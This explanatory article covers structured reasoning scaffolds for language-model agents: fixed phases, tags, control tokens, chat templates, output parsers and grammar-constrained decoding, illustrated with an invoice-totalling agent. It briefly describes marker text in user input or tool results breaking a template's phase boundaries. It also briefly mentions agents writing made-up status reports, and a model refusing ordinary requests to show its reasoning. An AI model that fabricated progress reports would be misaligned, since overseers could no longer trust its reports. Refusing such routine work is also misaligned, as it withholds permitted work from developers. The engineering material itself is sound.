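# Structured reasoning scaffolds for language-model agents: fixed phases, reserved tags and control tokens

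## What is a structured reasoning scaffold?

A structured reasoning scaffold makes a language-model agent write its work in named sections in a fixed order. Each section, called a phase, has a set purpose. A common sequence is a plan, some thinking, an action, and a reflection on the action's result. The scaffold consists of the instructions to the model, the markers that separate the sections, and the program that reads the model's output.

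A structured reasoning scaffold follows two rules. The phases come in a fixed order, and the markers that separate them never occur in free text, which is any text whose content is otherwise unrestricted, such as the inside of a phase, a user's message, or the contents of a file that a tool has fetched. These rules exist because a language model produces a single unbroken stream of output, and a program has to act on parts of that stream without understanding any of it.

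### Tokens, tags and control tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into chunks, called tokens, and replaces each chunk with a number. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes these numbers as integers that index into the model's vocabulary, the fixed list of all the chunks it can take in or put out. The vocabulary of OpenAI's two open-weight models has 201,088 entries, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025). Common words tend to have their own entries. Rarer words are split into several pieces, or in the extreme case into single characters or bytes, as the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705* explain. The model takes in a sequence of numbers and generates new ones one at a time, and the tokenizer turns the result back into text.

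A conversation also reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, although it appears on screen as separate messages. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library for running models, calls this the critical insight for understanding chat models. The sequence therefore needs markers to show where the user's message stops and the model's reply begins. A chat template is a fixed layout that puts these markers around every message before the text reaches the model. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) prints an example for Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A user asks what 2+2 is, and the model answers "4." The exchange takes forty tokens, of which seven are the question and two are the answer. The other thirty-one are markers, role names, line breaks and a standing instruction that the template adds automatically.

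Even chat models that started from the same base model can use different templates. One model based on Mistral-7B wraps each user message in a pair of instruction markers, while another puts the speaker's role before every message. Hugging Face warns that such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Many templates also end with a marker that opens the model's turn. Without it, the model may continue writing the user's message.

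A tag is a marker written as text, typically a word in angle brackets. A control token is a single vocabulary entry that the model's developers have reserved for marking turns, roles, reasoning or tool calls. A tokenizer may encode a tag as one control token or as several ordinary tokens, and a reader cannot tell which from the text alone.

Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* shows why it matters whether a marker is a reserved token or ordinary text. Mistral's first tokenizer treated instruction markers as ordinary characters. Each marker could take three tokens, which was wasteful because markers appear in every message. More seriously, users could break the template by typing the same characters into their own messages. Later versions gave each marker its own token number. People still use a written form to discuss the marker, but typing it should produce ordinary text. This protection fails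 if any software along the way converts the typed characters into the reserved number.

One model can use both forms. In Qwen2.5, the markers around a tool call are single tokens, numbers 151657 and 151658. The tag that opens a tool's result is ordinary text, which takes four tokens in Hugging Face's printed example (27, 14172, 9655 and 397). The final angle bracket is token 397 in the opening tag, where it merges with the line break that follows, and token 29 in the closing tag, where no line break follows. A program can therefore find the end of a tool call by looking for one number, but to find the end of a tool result, it is better off turning the tokens back into text and searching that. The same is usually true for tags that developers invent for their own prompts. Anthropic tells users of its Claude models that it trained them on no canonical set of tag names, so a plan tag or a reflect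 tag in a Claude prompt is ordinary text.

### The agent loop

Wolfe's *Agentic RL* defines an agent as a language model running in a loop, with tools and its own reasoning to draw on. The model only writes text, and a separate program runs the tools, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. The program sends the model the conversation so far, a list of available tools and the input format for each. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and gives its input values. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another request. A single question can lead to hundreds of rounds.

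Many agents now run on reasoning models, which write a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer or act. Models learn to produce this text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and an automatic check or a second model scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices that led to high scores.

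### Two invoices

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to total two invoices, both of which sit in one file. The scaffold prescribes four phases in the order plan, think, act, reflect, each with an opening and a closing marker. The program inserts the tool's result after the action. The complete trace, with the markers left out, looks like this:

| Section | Text |
|---|---|
| Plan | Read the file, take the amount due from each invoice, add the two amounts. |
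| Think | Both invoices are in invoices.txt, so one read is enough. I want the amounts after tax. |
| Act | Call the file-reading tool on invoices.txt. |
| Tool result (from the program) | Invoice 2041, Harlow Office Supply, 3 March, 12 chairs, £1,440 due. Note: sent again on request [here the file contains the characters of a closing think tag]. |
| Reflect | The second invoice has the same number, date, goods and amount as the first. It is a duplicate, and adding it would count the chairs twice. |
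| Plan | Count invoice 2041 once and tell the user about the copy. |
| Think | One invoice at £1,440 makes the total £1,440. The original plan would have given £2,880. |
| Act | Answer the user: the total is £1,440, because the second invoice is a copy of the first. |

The answer ends the loop, so no reflection follows it. The odd characters in the note may have a mundane origin. For example, the supplier may have drafted its paperwork with a language model and not cleaned up the output. The characters are free text and don't mark the end of a phase, but a program that searches plain text can't distinguish them from the marker that ends a think phase.

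### What the program does with the markers

The program around the model has to find the action in the model's output. This is easy in the invoice trace because each turn has one act phase. But a think phase may mention actions that the agent should not take. If the agent had written "I could delete the copy" while thinking, only the markers would have shown the program that this was a thought and not an instruction to delete the file. Anthropic's rule of thumb for developers is that if they are writing a search pattern to extract a decision from a model's prose, that decision should have been a tool call.

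The program also has to find where the reasoning starts and ends so that it can hide the reasoning from the bookkeeper, log it for an auditor or drop it. OpenAI's open-weight models label each message with a channel that shows who should see it, and the company says that programs should remove the reasoning from past turns as a conversation continues.

The scaffold also has to stop the model once it has asked for invoices.txt, because the next text in the conversation has to come from the disk. If the model kept running, it would quite possibly make up a plausible pair of invoices. Wolfe describes how Qwen3, the successor to Qwen2.5, halts at the closing marker of a tool call, after which the program reads the request and runs it.

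The code that does this work depends on both rules. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, includes a component that splits the output of Qwen models into reasoning and answer. In recent versions of these models, the chat template writes the opening think tag into the prompt, so the model's output contains only the closing one. The component treats everything before the closing tag as reasoning, which works only because the reasoning always comes first. If a model gave its answer before its thinking, the user would see the thinking and the answer would go only to the log.

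When an output breaks the marker rule, different programs can disagree about which part of it is the answer. vLLM splits a finished output at the first closing think tag, while Qwen's published sample code for Qwen3 splits it at the last occurrence of token 151668, the control token for that tag. The two agree when the marker appears exactly once. If it appears twice, vLLM treats the text between the markers as part of the answer, and Qwen's code treats it as reasoning. If the marker is missing, vLLM by default treats the output as cut off early and returns all of it as reasoning, with no answer, whereas Qwen's code returns all of it as the answer, with no reasoning.

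The two methods inside vLLM can also give different results for the same output. The streaming method, used when the user sees text as the model writes it, checks for the closing tag's token ID, not its characters. If a model spelled out the tag in ordinary tokens, the non-streaming method would split the output there, but the streaming method would miss the tag. It would be harsh to call any of this a bug, since each piece of code interprets malformed traces in a reasonable way. The two rules are meant to make such interpretation unnecessary.

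### Three aims

People want different things from scaffolds, and arguments for scaffolds often conflate these goals. One is better task performance, since an agent that has to plan before it acts and reflect afterwards may catch a duplicate invoice. Another is reliable parsing, so that the program always finds the tool call. The third is reasoning that other people can read, since a bookkeeper who sees a total half the expected size may want to know why. The legibility of a trace is how well a reader can follow it, whether or not it is correct.

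Anthropic lists accuracy and ease of parsing together as reasons to use tags in prompts. Combining these aims is harmless in a page of tips, but it causes more trouble when readers treat a result on one aim as evidence about another. One of the best-known training runs shows how much results on different aims can differ.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which the company trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The prompt told the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and correct format. The company said it rewarded format because clearly marked reasoning would be easier to interpret and analyse. During training, the model's average single-attempt score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from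 15.6% to 77.9%. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one trace. The tags showed readers where the reasoning was but didn't help them follow it, which is about what one would expect, since the reward didn't take clarity into account.

For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. The traces became more readable, but performance fell slightly. R1-Zero used the same template throughout training, and there is no untagged run to compare it with, so its rise on AIME doesn't show whether the tags helped its reasoning, hurt it or made no difference.

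A program can reliably separate a model's reasoning from its tool calls even when it cannot read the reasoning. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, receives the two as separate items. According to Bolin, a reasoning item contains a short summary and a block of encrypted text that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt. The program on the user's machine stores the encrypted text and sends it back with the next request, while the user sees the summary.

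The invoice agent could fail in the same ways. It might put every marker in the right place and still report the wrong total, £2,880, which a count of well-formed outputs would miss. Or it might spot the duplicate and reach the right total but leave out the closing think marker, in which case a program with vLLM's default behaviour would give the bookkeeper no answer. A test of whether the model can recognise duplicates would miss that failure. Neither check would show whether the bookkeeper could follow the reasoning, because someone has to read it to find out.

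## Which formats do agents use?

In the earliest agent formats, a developer wrote a prompt that described the sections or gave a few worked examples, and the model copied the layout. From 2025, companies trained their models to produce the sections, and much of the planning and review moved into a reasoning trace that users mostly don't see.

### Formats written into the prompt

Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", in 2022. A ReAct trace repeats a labelled thought, action and observation. The model writes the thought and the action, and the program adds the action's result as the observation. In the version that answered questions from Wikipedia, an action was a command with its input in square brackets. The model could search for an article, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer. In this format, the invoice agent would write "Thought 1: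 Both invoices are in one file" and then "Action 1: Read[invoices.txt]". The program would stop it there and add "Observation 1:" with the contents of the file. The model would continue from "Thought 2" until it wrote "Finish[£1,440]".

ReAct's markers are everyday words that can also turn up in ordinary writing. *Langchain Agents React* documents a parser that recognises a tool request by the labels "Action:" and "Action Input:", and the end of the task by "Final Answer:". If a thought included the worksheet heading "Final Answer:", a parser that only searched for those words would end the run early.

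ReAct has no section for an overall plan or for a review of the whole attempt, but two methods from 2023 added them. Plan-and-solve prompting, by Lei Wang and colleagues, asks the model to understand the problem, devise a plan and then carry it out step by step. It uses no markers, so a second request to the model has to extract the answer. Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, adds a written review between attempts. A test or another model scores the first attempt, the agent's model writes what went wrong, and the program puts that note into the prompt for the next attempt. After a wrong total of £2,880, the note might be "check for repeated invoice numbers".

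Google's Agent Development Kit, a library for building agents, puts planning and acting into one tagged format. According to *Provider-neutral planning runtime*, the documentation of a related Erlang project, Google's kit has one planner that configures a model's native thinking and another, PlanReActPlanner, that uses tagged sections. The tags appear in full in rs-adk's *Plan-ReAct planner*, a third-party port to the programming language Rust, whose wording may differ from Google's:

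- `/*PLANNING*/` opens a numbered plan that covers the whole query and takes the available tools into account.
- `/*REASONING*/` opens the reasoning for a step, before the agent acts on it.
- `/*ACTION*/` opens the execution of one step, with a tool if necessary.
- `/*REPLANNING*/` opens a new plan, if new information has changed the approach.
- `/*FINAL_ANSWER*/` opens the answer, once all the steps are complete.

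There are no closing tags, so each section runs until the next one starts. After the model replies, the port's code deletes every line that contains a planning, replanning or reasoning tag. The instructions don't require a tag to be on its own line, so if the invoice agent wrote its plan on the same line as the tag, the code would delete the plan too.

### Formats built into models

R1-Zero's template, which DeepSeek-AI published in January 2025, has two pairs of tags, `<think>` and `<answer>`. It has no section for an action because the problems needed no tools. Many later reasoning models kept the `<think>` tags and dropped the `<answer>` tags, so everything after the closing `</think>` tag counts as the answer.

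Agents also need a place for tool calls. *ChatML vs Harmony*, a Hugging Face post, describes the common solution in ChatML, a chat template that many open models use. Control tokens mark the start and end of each message, think tags enclose the reasoning, and XML-style tags enclose the tool calls. The format inside a tool call varies by company. *Structural Tag Usage*, the manual for XGrammar, a library that constrains model output, lists separate styles for Qwen, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM models. Qwen's style puts an input's name in the opening tag, while GLM's puts the name and the value in separate pairs of tags.

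OpenAI took a different approach with Harmony, the format of its open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenAI published the guide on 5 August 2025, and its readme for the format warns that the models will not work correctly without it. Each message starts with a control token, followed by the role of the writer in plain text. If the model is the writer, a second control token and the name of a channel come next. Another control token opens the body of the message, and a last one closes it. There are three channels:

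- *Analysis* holds the raw reasoning.
- *Commentary* holds calls to the developer's tools and short notes to the user about them, known as preambles.
- *Final* holds the answer.

A tool call's header also includes the tool's name, and the call ends with a special token that hands control to the program. The invoice agent would reason in the analysis channel, perhaps tell the user in commentary that it was about to open the file, and then send the tool call in a second commentary message. After the program returned the file, the agent would use the analysis channel to note the duplicate and the final channel to give the total. Harmony has no separate sections for a plan or a reflection, so both would go into analysis.

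Software that handles Harmony has to treat the channels differently. Users should see preambles but not analysis, although both come before the answer. *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user's report on the Hugging Face page for gpt-oss-120b, lists preambles among several mismatches between the model's chat template and OpenAI's published format. The channels also differ in how long their contents should stay in the conversation. vLLM has a function that finds the latest message in the final channel and deletes all analysis before it. It keeps later analysis because the agent may still be between tool calls.

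OpenAI's hosted models make a similar distinction through their programming interface. In OpenAI's *Compact a response*, a field named "phase" labels each of the model's messages as commentary or final answer. For GPT-5.3-Codex and later models, developers should send these labels back with the conversation, since dropping them can degrade performance. The handling of old reasoning has changed more, since GPT-5.6 can reuse reasoning from earlier turns, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, whereas with gpt-oss the program should delete it.

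Anthropic's models return a list of labelled blocks, so developers never have to write or search for a marker. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes the layout. A thinking block has a field for readable text and a signature field that contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. A text block holds the answer, and a tool-use block holds a tool request. When the program returns the tool's result, it must also send back the thinking blocks unchanged. Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes internal XML tags into its visible output when thinking is off, so there is probably a tagged format underneath.

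When models think in the agent loop has changed since early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote its thinking before it requested a tool, but according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking with tool use*, it wrote no more until the user's next message, so it had no reflect phase after a tool result. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains that developers could turn on thinking between tool calls in most Claude 4 models through an optional setting. They also set a target of at least 1,024 tokens for the amount of thinking. Newer models can think between tool calls without an extra setting, and they adjust the amount of thinking to the task. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, rejects both a fixed target and any request to turn thinking off.

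Users see less of this thinking than they used to. No setting returns the raw reasoning. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but recent Claude models return an empty text field by default. Some of these models also write progress updates, short notes for the person watching the agent, with at most one before each tool call. Anthropic's example is a two-sentence update containing a reflection, that some code never refreshes an expired login token, and a plan to edit the code to fix it. A beta setting shows users these updates and keeps the rest of the thinking hidden.

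### Sections for evidence

Agents that search for information may also have to deal with pages of text that have little to do with the question. *OThink-SRR1* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trains a search agent with five kinds of section. The model writes its reasoning in think tags and a Wikipedia search in query tags. The program runs the search and inserts the results in documents tags. The model then extracts the relevant facts into a section tagged "documents_refine". It can repeat this cycle before giving a short answer in answer tags, inside a box command that makes the result easy to find. The prompt forbids any text outside the model's four sections.

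After the model writes its extract, the program removes the original documents from the conversation. This saves tokens and keeps irrelevant text out of later reasoning, but it makes any omission permanent. If the invoice agent extracted only "two invoices, £1,440 due on each", it would lose the invoice numbers, which were the best evidence that the second invoice was a copy.

Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-R1*, start from documents that a search has already found and add a section for reorganising them. The opening tag contains the word "format", a colon and the name of a layout, and the closing tag repeats the name. The prompt offers five layouts:

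- a chunk, which is a self-contained summary in prose
- a knowledge graph, which lists facts as pairs of things and the relation between them
- a table
- a catalogue, which describes each item by the same set of details
- an algorithm, which is a step-by-step procedure

The model may also invent its own layout and may think and reformat several times before it answers, but it may not copy descriptive passages straight from the documents. For the invoice task, a table would be the natural choice because it makes two identical rows easy to spot.

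Reformatting can also lose details, so during training Wu and colleagues had the model answer each question a second time from the reformatted evidence alone, and rewarded it if the answer was still correct. Their markers, which they call control tokens, are in practice tags in ordinary text, because a vocabulary can't contain a reserved entry for every layout name a model might invent.

### The formats side by side

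| Format | Sections | Markers | Who writes each section | What users see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Thought, action, observation, repeated | Text labels | Program writes observations; model writes the rest | Developer decides |
| Plan-and-solve | Plan, worked solution | None | Model | Developer decides |
| Reflexion | Attempt, score, written review, new attempt | None between stages | Model writes attempts and reviews; a test or another model gives the score | Developer decides |
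| Plan-ReAct | Planning, reasoning, action, replanning if needed, final answer | Text tags without closing tags | Model; tool results come from the program | Developer decides |
| DeepSeek-R1 template | Think, answer | Text tags in the prompt; control tokens for thinking in some later models, such as Qwen3 | Model | Developer decides |
| Harmony | Analysis, commentary, final | Control tokens, with role and channel names in text | Model; tool results come from the program | Preambles and final answer |
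| Claude thinking blocks | Thinking, optional progress update, tool call, answer | Labelled fields in the reply | Model; another model summarises the thinking; tool results come from the program | Answer, plus summaries or updates if the developer turns them on |
| OThink-SRR1 | Think, query, documents, refined documents, answer | Text tags | Program writes documents; model writes the rest | Developer decides |
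| Structure-R1 | Think, format, answer | Text tags with a variable layout name | Model | Developer decides |

### One stream or separate calls

Most of these formats put all the phases in a single conversation. The model can draw on everything it has written so far, but it may skip a phase or write it in the wrong place.

A program can instead make a separate request to a model for each phase. Each phase then ends when the model's reply ends, and the program fixes the order. Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.reasoning.react*, part of a library for simulations with language-model agents, uses two passes. It disables tools in the first, so the model can reason about an action but can't take it, and allows them in the second. The agent in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *PlanningAgent Documentation* generates a plan, reflects on it and writes up the final version in separate stages. Google's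 kit also includes planners that run whole sub-agents one after another, in parallel or in a loop.

A separate call contains only what the program passes to it, which can help with reviews. In the invoice task, an agent that planned to "add the two amounts" would still have that plan in its context when it checked the total. A second agent that received only the file and the total would start without the mistaken assumption. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that verifiers with a fresh context tend to do better than a model that criticises its own work, although it gives no figures.

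The drawback is that the program may have to send the same material several times, and some of the earlier reasoning may not carry over. Only Claude Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 can read Fable 5.2's encrypted thinking. If Fable 5.2 plans a task and a smaller Claude model carries it out, the smaller model gets none of the thinking behind the plan, so the plan itself has to be in ordinary text.

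### What explicit phases add to a reasoning model

Some developers of agent software treat tagged phases as a substitute for built-in reasoning. tRPC Group, whose agent framework uses the same five tags as Plan-ReAct, recommends its tagged planner for models without built-in reasoning. A reasoning model can already plan before it acts and review results between tool calls, so prompting it to go through the same phases may only make it repeat that work.

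Instructions to reproduce internal reasoning in the reply can trigger a refusal on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's recent models, and the application may then have to fall back on an older model. Anthropic advises developers to check old prompts for instructions to reflect or show thinking. In the invoice scaffold, the visible think phase might cause a refusal, and the reflect phase might too.

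Detailed instructions about how to think can also be counterproductive. Anthropic wrote in an older guide, *Extended thinking tips*, that Claude often did better when asked in general terms to think deeply than when given prescribed steps. The company now warns that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse. This is Anthropic's advice about its own models, and it comes without published measurements. Anthropic still suggests lighter guidance in *Prompting best practices*, such as asking a model to reflect carefully on the quality of tool results before choosing the next step, without tags or a fixed sequence.

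An explicit phase seems most useful when it gives the model a specific task. Anthropic recommends telling Fable 5 to check every claim against a tool result before it reports progress on a long task. In the company's tests, this instruction nearly eliminated made-up status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. A bare "reflect" heading would leave the model to decide what to check, which it already does in its own reasoning.

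Separate sections also let people and programs act on specific parts of an agent's output. A bookkeeper can approve a written plan before the agent pays an invoice, but not if the plan is inside an encrypted block. A program can check whether a search query was relevant or whether an extract matches its source. Liang and colleagues give such checks as one reason for their tags. For text that a user must see word for word, Anthropic suggests a tool that only displays a message. Tool inputs are never summarised, so the program can show the message exactly as written. However, Fable 5 rarely uses the tool unless the prompt also explains when to call it.

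## How is the format enforced while the model writes?

An agent has to keep its format on every turn, and a run can have hundreds of turns. If a model writes 98% of its turns correctly formatted and errors are independent, the chance that fifty turns are all well formed is 0.98^50, or about 36%. For two hundred turns, it is under 2%. A 2% error rate, which a chat user might hardly notice, would therefore break most long runs.

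### Instructions, stop strings and retries

The weakest method is to describe the format in the prompt and show some examples. For the invoice agent, the prompt would name the four phases, give their tags and perhaps include a complete trace from another task. Anthropic recommends using descriptive tag names and keeping them consistent across prompts. Examples help with details that are tedious to describe, such as whether a closing tag goes on its own line. Prompting makes the correct format more likely, but every token in the vocabulary remains possible at every step, so no wording can raise compliance from 98% to 100%.

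A stop string is text that makes the server stop generating as soon as the model writes it. With the closing act tag as the stop string, the invoice agent halts after it requests invoices.txt. This works only if the model writes the tag exactly, so if it writes "Act" with a capital letter, generation continues. A stop string can also end a turn too early, for instance if the agent quotes the closing act tag while it is still thinking.

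The program can also parse each finished turn and ask for a new one if the format is wrong. With one retry, a turn fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. The chance that all fifty turns succeed rises to 0.9996^50, or 98%. For two hundred turns it is 92%.

These figures assume that the second attempt is independent of the first, which may be too optimistic. If the 2% of failures all come from files the model consistently fails on, a retry will fail in the same way and the figure for fifty turns will stay at 36%. Including the parser's error message in the second request may help, because it changes the model's input.

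Retries have an advantage over some stronger methods because sampling until an output is valid preserves the model's relative preferences among valid outputs, as Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. If the model is twice as likely to write one valid answer as another, that ratio stays the same after the invalid answers are discarded. The average number of attempts depends on how often the model gets the format right. It is 1.02 at a success rate of 98%, but 100 at 1%.

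The program should parse the whole turn before it runs any tool. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a retry may repeat a change that an earlier call already made. Retrying a call that only reads invoices.txt is harmless, but retrying one that pays an invoice could pay it twice. The survey describes RAC, a system that records what each tool call did. After a failure, it can retry the call, look for an alternative or try to undo the earlier effects.

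### Prefilling the opening tag

In prefilling, the program writes the first words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. If those words are the opening plan tag, the reply always starts with a plan phase. Anthropic's older guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling to skip introductions and get structured formats such as JSON.

Prefilling alone guarantees only the text that the program writes, but combined with stop strings it can fix the order of all the phases. The program writes the opening plan tag, stops the model at the closing one, then adds the opening think tag and lets the model continue. The program always determines which phase comes next, although the model can still keep writing without closing the current one.

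Prefilling is now mainly an option for open models. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 no longer support it, according to Classmethod's *I tried two patterns of Structured outputs with the Claude API* (2026). With open models, the chat template often does the prefilling, as when Qwen's template writes the opening think tag into the prompt. Stricter methods have to account for this, because if a grammar also required the opening tag, the tag would appear twice. XGrammar's *Tool Calling and Reasoning* describes a setting for templates that leave the tag out, which lets the model write one complete reasoning section or skip it.

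### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding checks the format before the model chooses each token, and blocks every token that would break it. It works as follows:

1. A developer writes a grammar, a set of rules that defines every acceptable output. A rule might be that a turn is a plan phase, then a think phase, then an act phase.
2. Software turns the grammar into an automaton. This is a device with a set of states, each of which stands for a position in the format, and rules for which text leads from one state to the next. Formats with nested parts, such as lists inside lists, also need a memory of which parts are still open.
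3. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software uses the current state to work out which tokens could still lead to a complete, acceptable output.
4. The software sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity. This is called masking.
5. A standard function turns the scores into probabilities. The masked tokens get a probability of zero, and the rest are scaled up so that they add to one, which is called renormalising.
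6. The program draws a token from these probabilities, the automaton moves to its next state, and the process repeats.

In symbols, if x is the text so far and t is a possible next token, the new probability q is

```
q(t | x) = p(t | x) · m(x, t) / Σ p(u | x) · m(x, u)
```

Here p is the model's own probability, and m is 1 if some acceptable output starts with x followed by t, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

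Suppose the invoice agent has two tools, read_file and list_files, and has just begun a tool call. The model gives "read" a probability of 0.5, "list" 0.3 and "open" 0.2. No tool name starts with "open", so the mask removes it. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.8, gives 0.625 for "read" and 0.375 for "list".

Only whoever runs the model can enforce the format this way, because it requires access to the probabilities at every step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that outside developers couldn't use the method with services such as OpenAI's, which kept the full probabilities private. Providers now apply the method themselves and let developers supply the format.

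Token boundaries don't always match the boundaries between grammar symbols. Qwen2.5, for example, has a single token that combines a closing bracket and a line break. If a grammar allows a tag but no line break after it, the mask blocks that token, and the model has to divide the text into tokens in a way it may rarely have seen in training. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that such mismatches can make answers less accurate, and proposed a method that intervenes as little as possible.

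Speed was another obstacle, since a naive program would have to check perhaps 200,000 tokens at every step. XGrammar avoids most of this work. Whether a token is acceptable usually depends only on the position in the grammar, so the software can store the answer for most tokens and check only the few that also depend on earlier text.

Agents make this harder because each request may come with a different set of tools. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a hundred requests, each with 500 tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. No request could reuse another's complete grammar, but the software could reuse 95.6% of the parts. In a separate test on realistic tool calls, preparing a grammar took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than a second in the previous version of XGrammar. With models of up to 8 billion parameters, the whole process came within 6% of the speed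 of unconstrained generation, so speed is no longer much of a reason to avoid the method.

### A grammar for the invoice agent

XGrammar's structural tags let a developer build a grammar from ready-made parts. A "sequence" puts parts in a fixed order. A "tag" consists of an opening marker, some content and a closing marker. "Triggered tags" allow ordinary text until a certain string appears, after which the output has to follow a stricter format. In simplified form, with the markers left out, the grammar for the agent's first turn looks like this:

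```
sequence
    tag "plan":    any_text
    tag "think":   any_text
    tag "act":     triggered_tags
                       trigger: <function=
                       tag "read_file":    JSON with one required text field, "path"
                       tag "list_files":   JSON with no fields
                       stop_after_first: true
```

At the start of the turn, the agent can only write the opening plan tag. Inside the plan, it can write almost anything, and it can write the closing tag at any point. XGrammar automatically finds the closing tag of the surrounding section and treats it as the end of the free text. After the plan closes, the agent can only write the opening think tag.

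In the act phase, the agent can write an answer in plain words or call a tool. When it writes "<function=", the grammar switches to the tool formats and allows only one of the two tool names next. After "read_file", the agent has to supply a path in the right format. The last setting ends the triggered part after one call, so only the closing act tag can follow.

The grammar covers a single turn because the program has to insert the tool's result before the agent can reflect on it. For later turns, the program uses a second grammar with a reflect tag at the top. One grammar with an optional reflect phase would also work, but then the agent could skip the reflection that would have caught the duplicate.

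A sequence allows no text between its parts, so a model that normally puts a line break between sections can't do so unless the developer includes the break in a marker, as XGrammar's example for Qwen's tool calls does. The think phase could also contain the text of a complete tool call, because the grammar treats it as ordinary words. The program should therefore look for calls only in the act phase, or the developer can add the trigger to the think phase's list of forbidden text.

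The developer also has to decide whether a marker is a string or a control token. By default, XGrammar treats markers as strings, so it accepts a marker spelled out in ordinary tokens, which vLLM's streaming method would miss. For some models, including Qwen3, a setting makes the grammar accept only the control token. According to XGrammar's *Advanced Topics of Structural Tag*, closing markers aren't detected automatically if the free text is defined by strings and the closing marker by a token.

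A correct grammar can also fail to have any effect because the server never applies it. In a proposed fix for vLLM, contributor CatherineSue described how the software silently ignored structural tags on some reasoning models. vLLM checked only once, before generation, whether the reasoning had ended. It had not, so vLLM never switched on the mask. Parsing the output is still worthwhile under constrained decoding, if only to detect such faults.

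Another mistake is to apply the grammar for the final answer to the whole run. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that a grammar that accepts only JSON of a certain form also blocks the tags that open a tool call. An invoice agent under such a grammar would have to report a total without reading the file. The act phase above avoids this because it allows both calls and answers. Some serving software now handles tool calls without any work by the developer. In NVIDIA's Dynamo, for example, structural tags are on by default for eligible requests (NVIDIA, *structural tag*).

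### How masking can distort choices

Masking checks whether a token can lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to produce a valid output after that token, so it can change the answer.

Suppose the bookkeeper's software prompts the agent for a recommendation, and the developer's grammar permits only "Pay both" and "Query duplicate". Without the grammar, the model would start with "Pay" 90% of the time and "Query" 10% of the time. After "Pay" it would write "both" only 1% of the time and nearly always write "once", which is the sensible advice but which the grammar doesn't permit. After "Query" it would always write "duplicate".

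| Output | Model's own probability | Share of valid outputs | Probability with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay once | 89.1% | Not valid | 0% |
| Pay both | 0.9% | 8% | 90% |
| Query duplicate | 10% | 92% | 10% |

The mask allows "Pay" because one valid answer begins with it, then blocks "once", which leaves "both". The agent recommends paying twice in 90% of cases, although only 8% of the valid outputs the model would have written without the mask recommend this. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes this kind of amplification to the method committing to the start of an output even if the most likely continuations are errors.

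Retrying each time the model wrote "Pay once" would have avoided the distortion, but it would have taken about nine attempts per answer. Of the accepted answers, 92% would have been "Query duplicate".

Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in a one, and it complied about 90% of the time. They then applied a grammar that accepted only 00000 and five-digit strings of zeros and ones starting with a one. Under masking, only 30% of the outputs ended in a one, because whenever the model started with a zero, it had to write four more.

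Their proposed correction, grammar-aligned decoding, gives each output the probability it has under the model, given that the output is valid. *AdapTrack* (2025) states the same goal in terms of relative odds, which should stay the same for any two valid outputs after the constraint is applied. In the recommendation example, "Query duplicate" should stay about eleven times as likely as "Pay both".

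To achieve this, the formula for masking needs one change. In place of m, which is either 0 or 1, it needs c(x, t), the probability that the model would finish with a valid output if it continued freely after t:

```
q(t | x) = p(t | x) · c(x, t) / Σ p(u | x) · c(x, u)
```

The value of c is 0.01 for "Pay" and 1 for "Query". The products are 0.009 and 0.1, so "Pay" gets 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%. Masking is equivalent to assuming that c is 1 for every token with at least one valid continuation.

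The exact value of c is usually impossible to compute because it depends on every possible continuation. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from earlier samples. It begins with ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removes along each path. If the first sample is "Pay both", the mask has removed 99% of the probability after "Pay", so ASAp lowers its estimate for "Pay" to 0.01. The next sample then has only an 8% chance of starting with "Pay". Park and colleagues proved that the estimates approach the true values as the number of samples grows.

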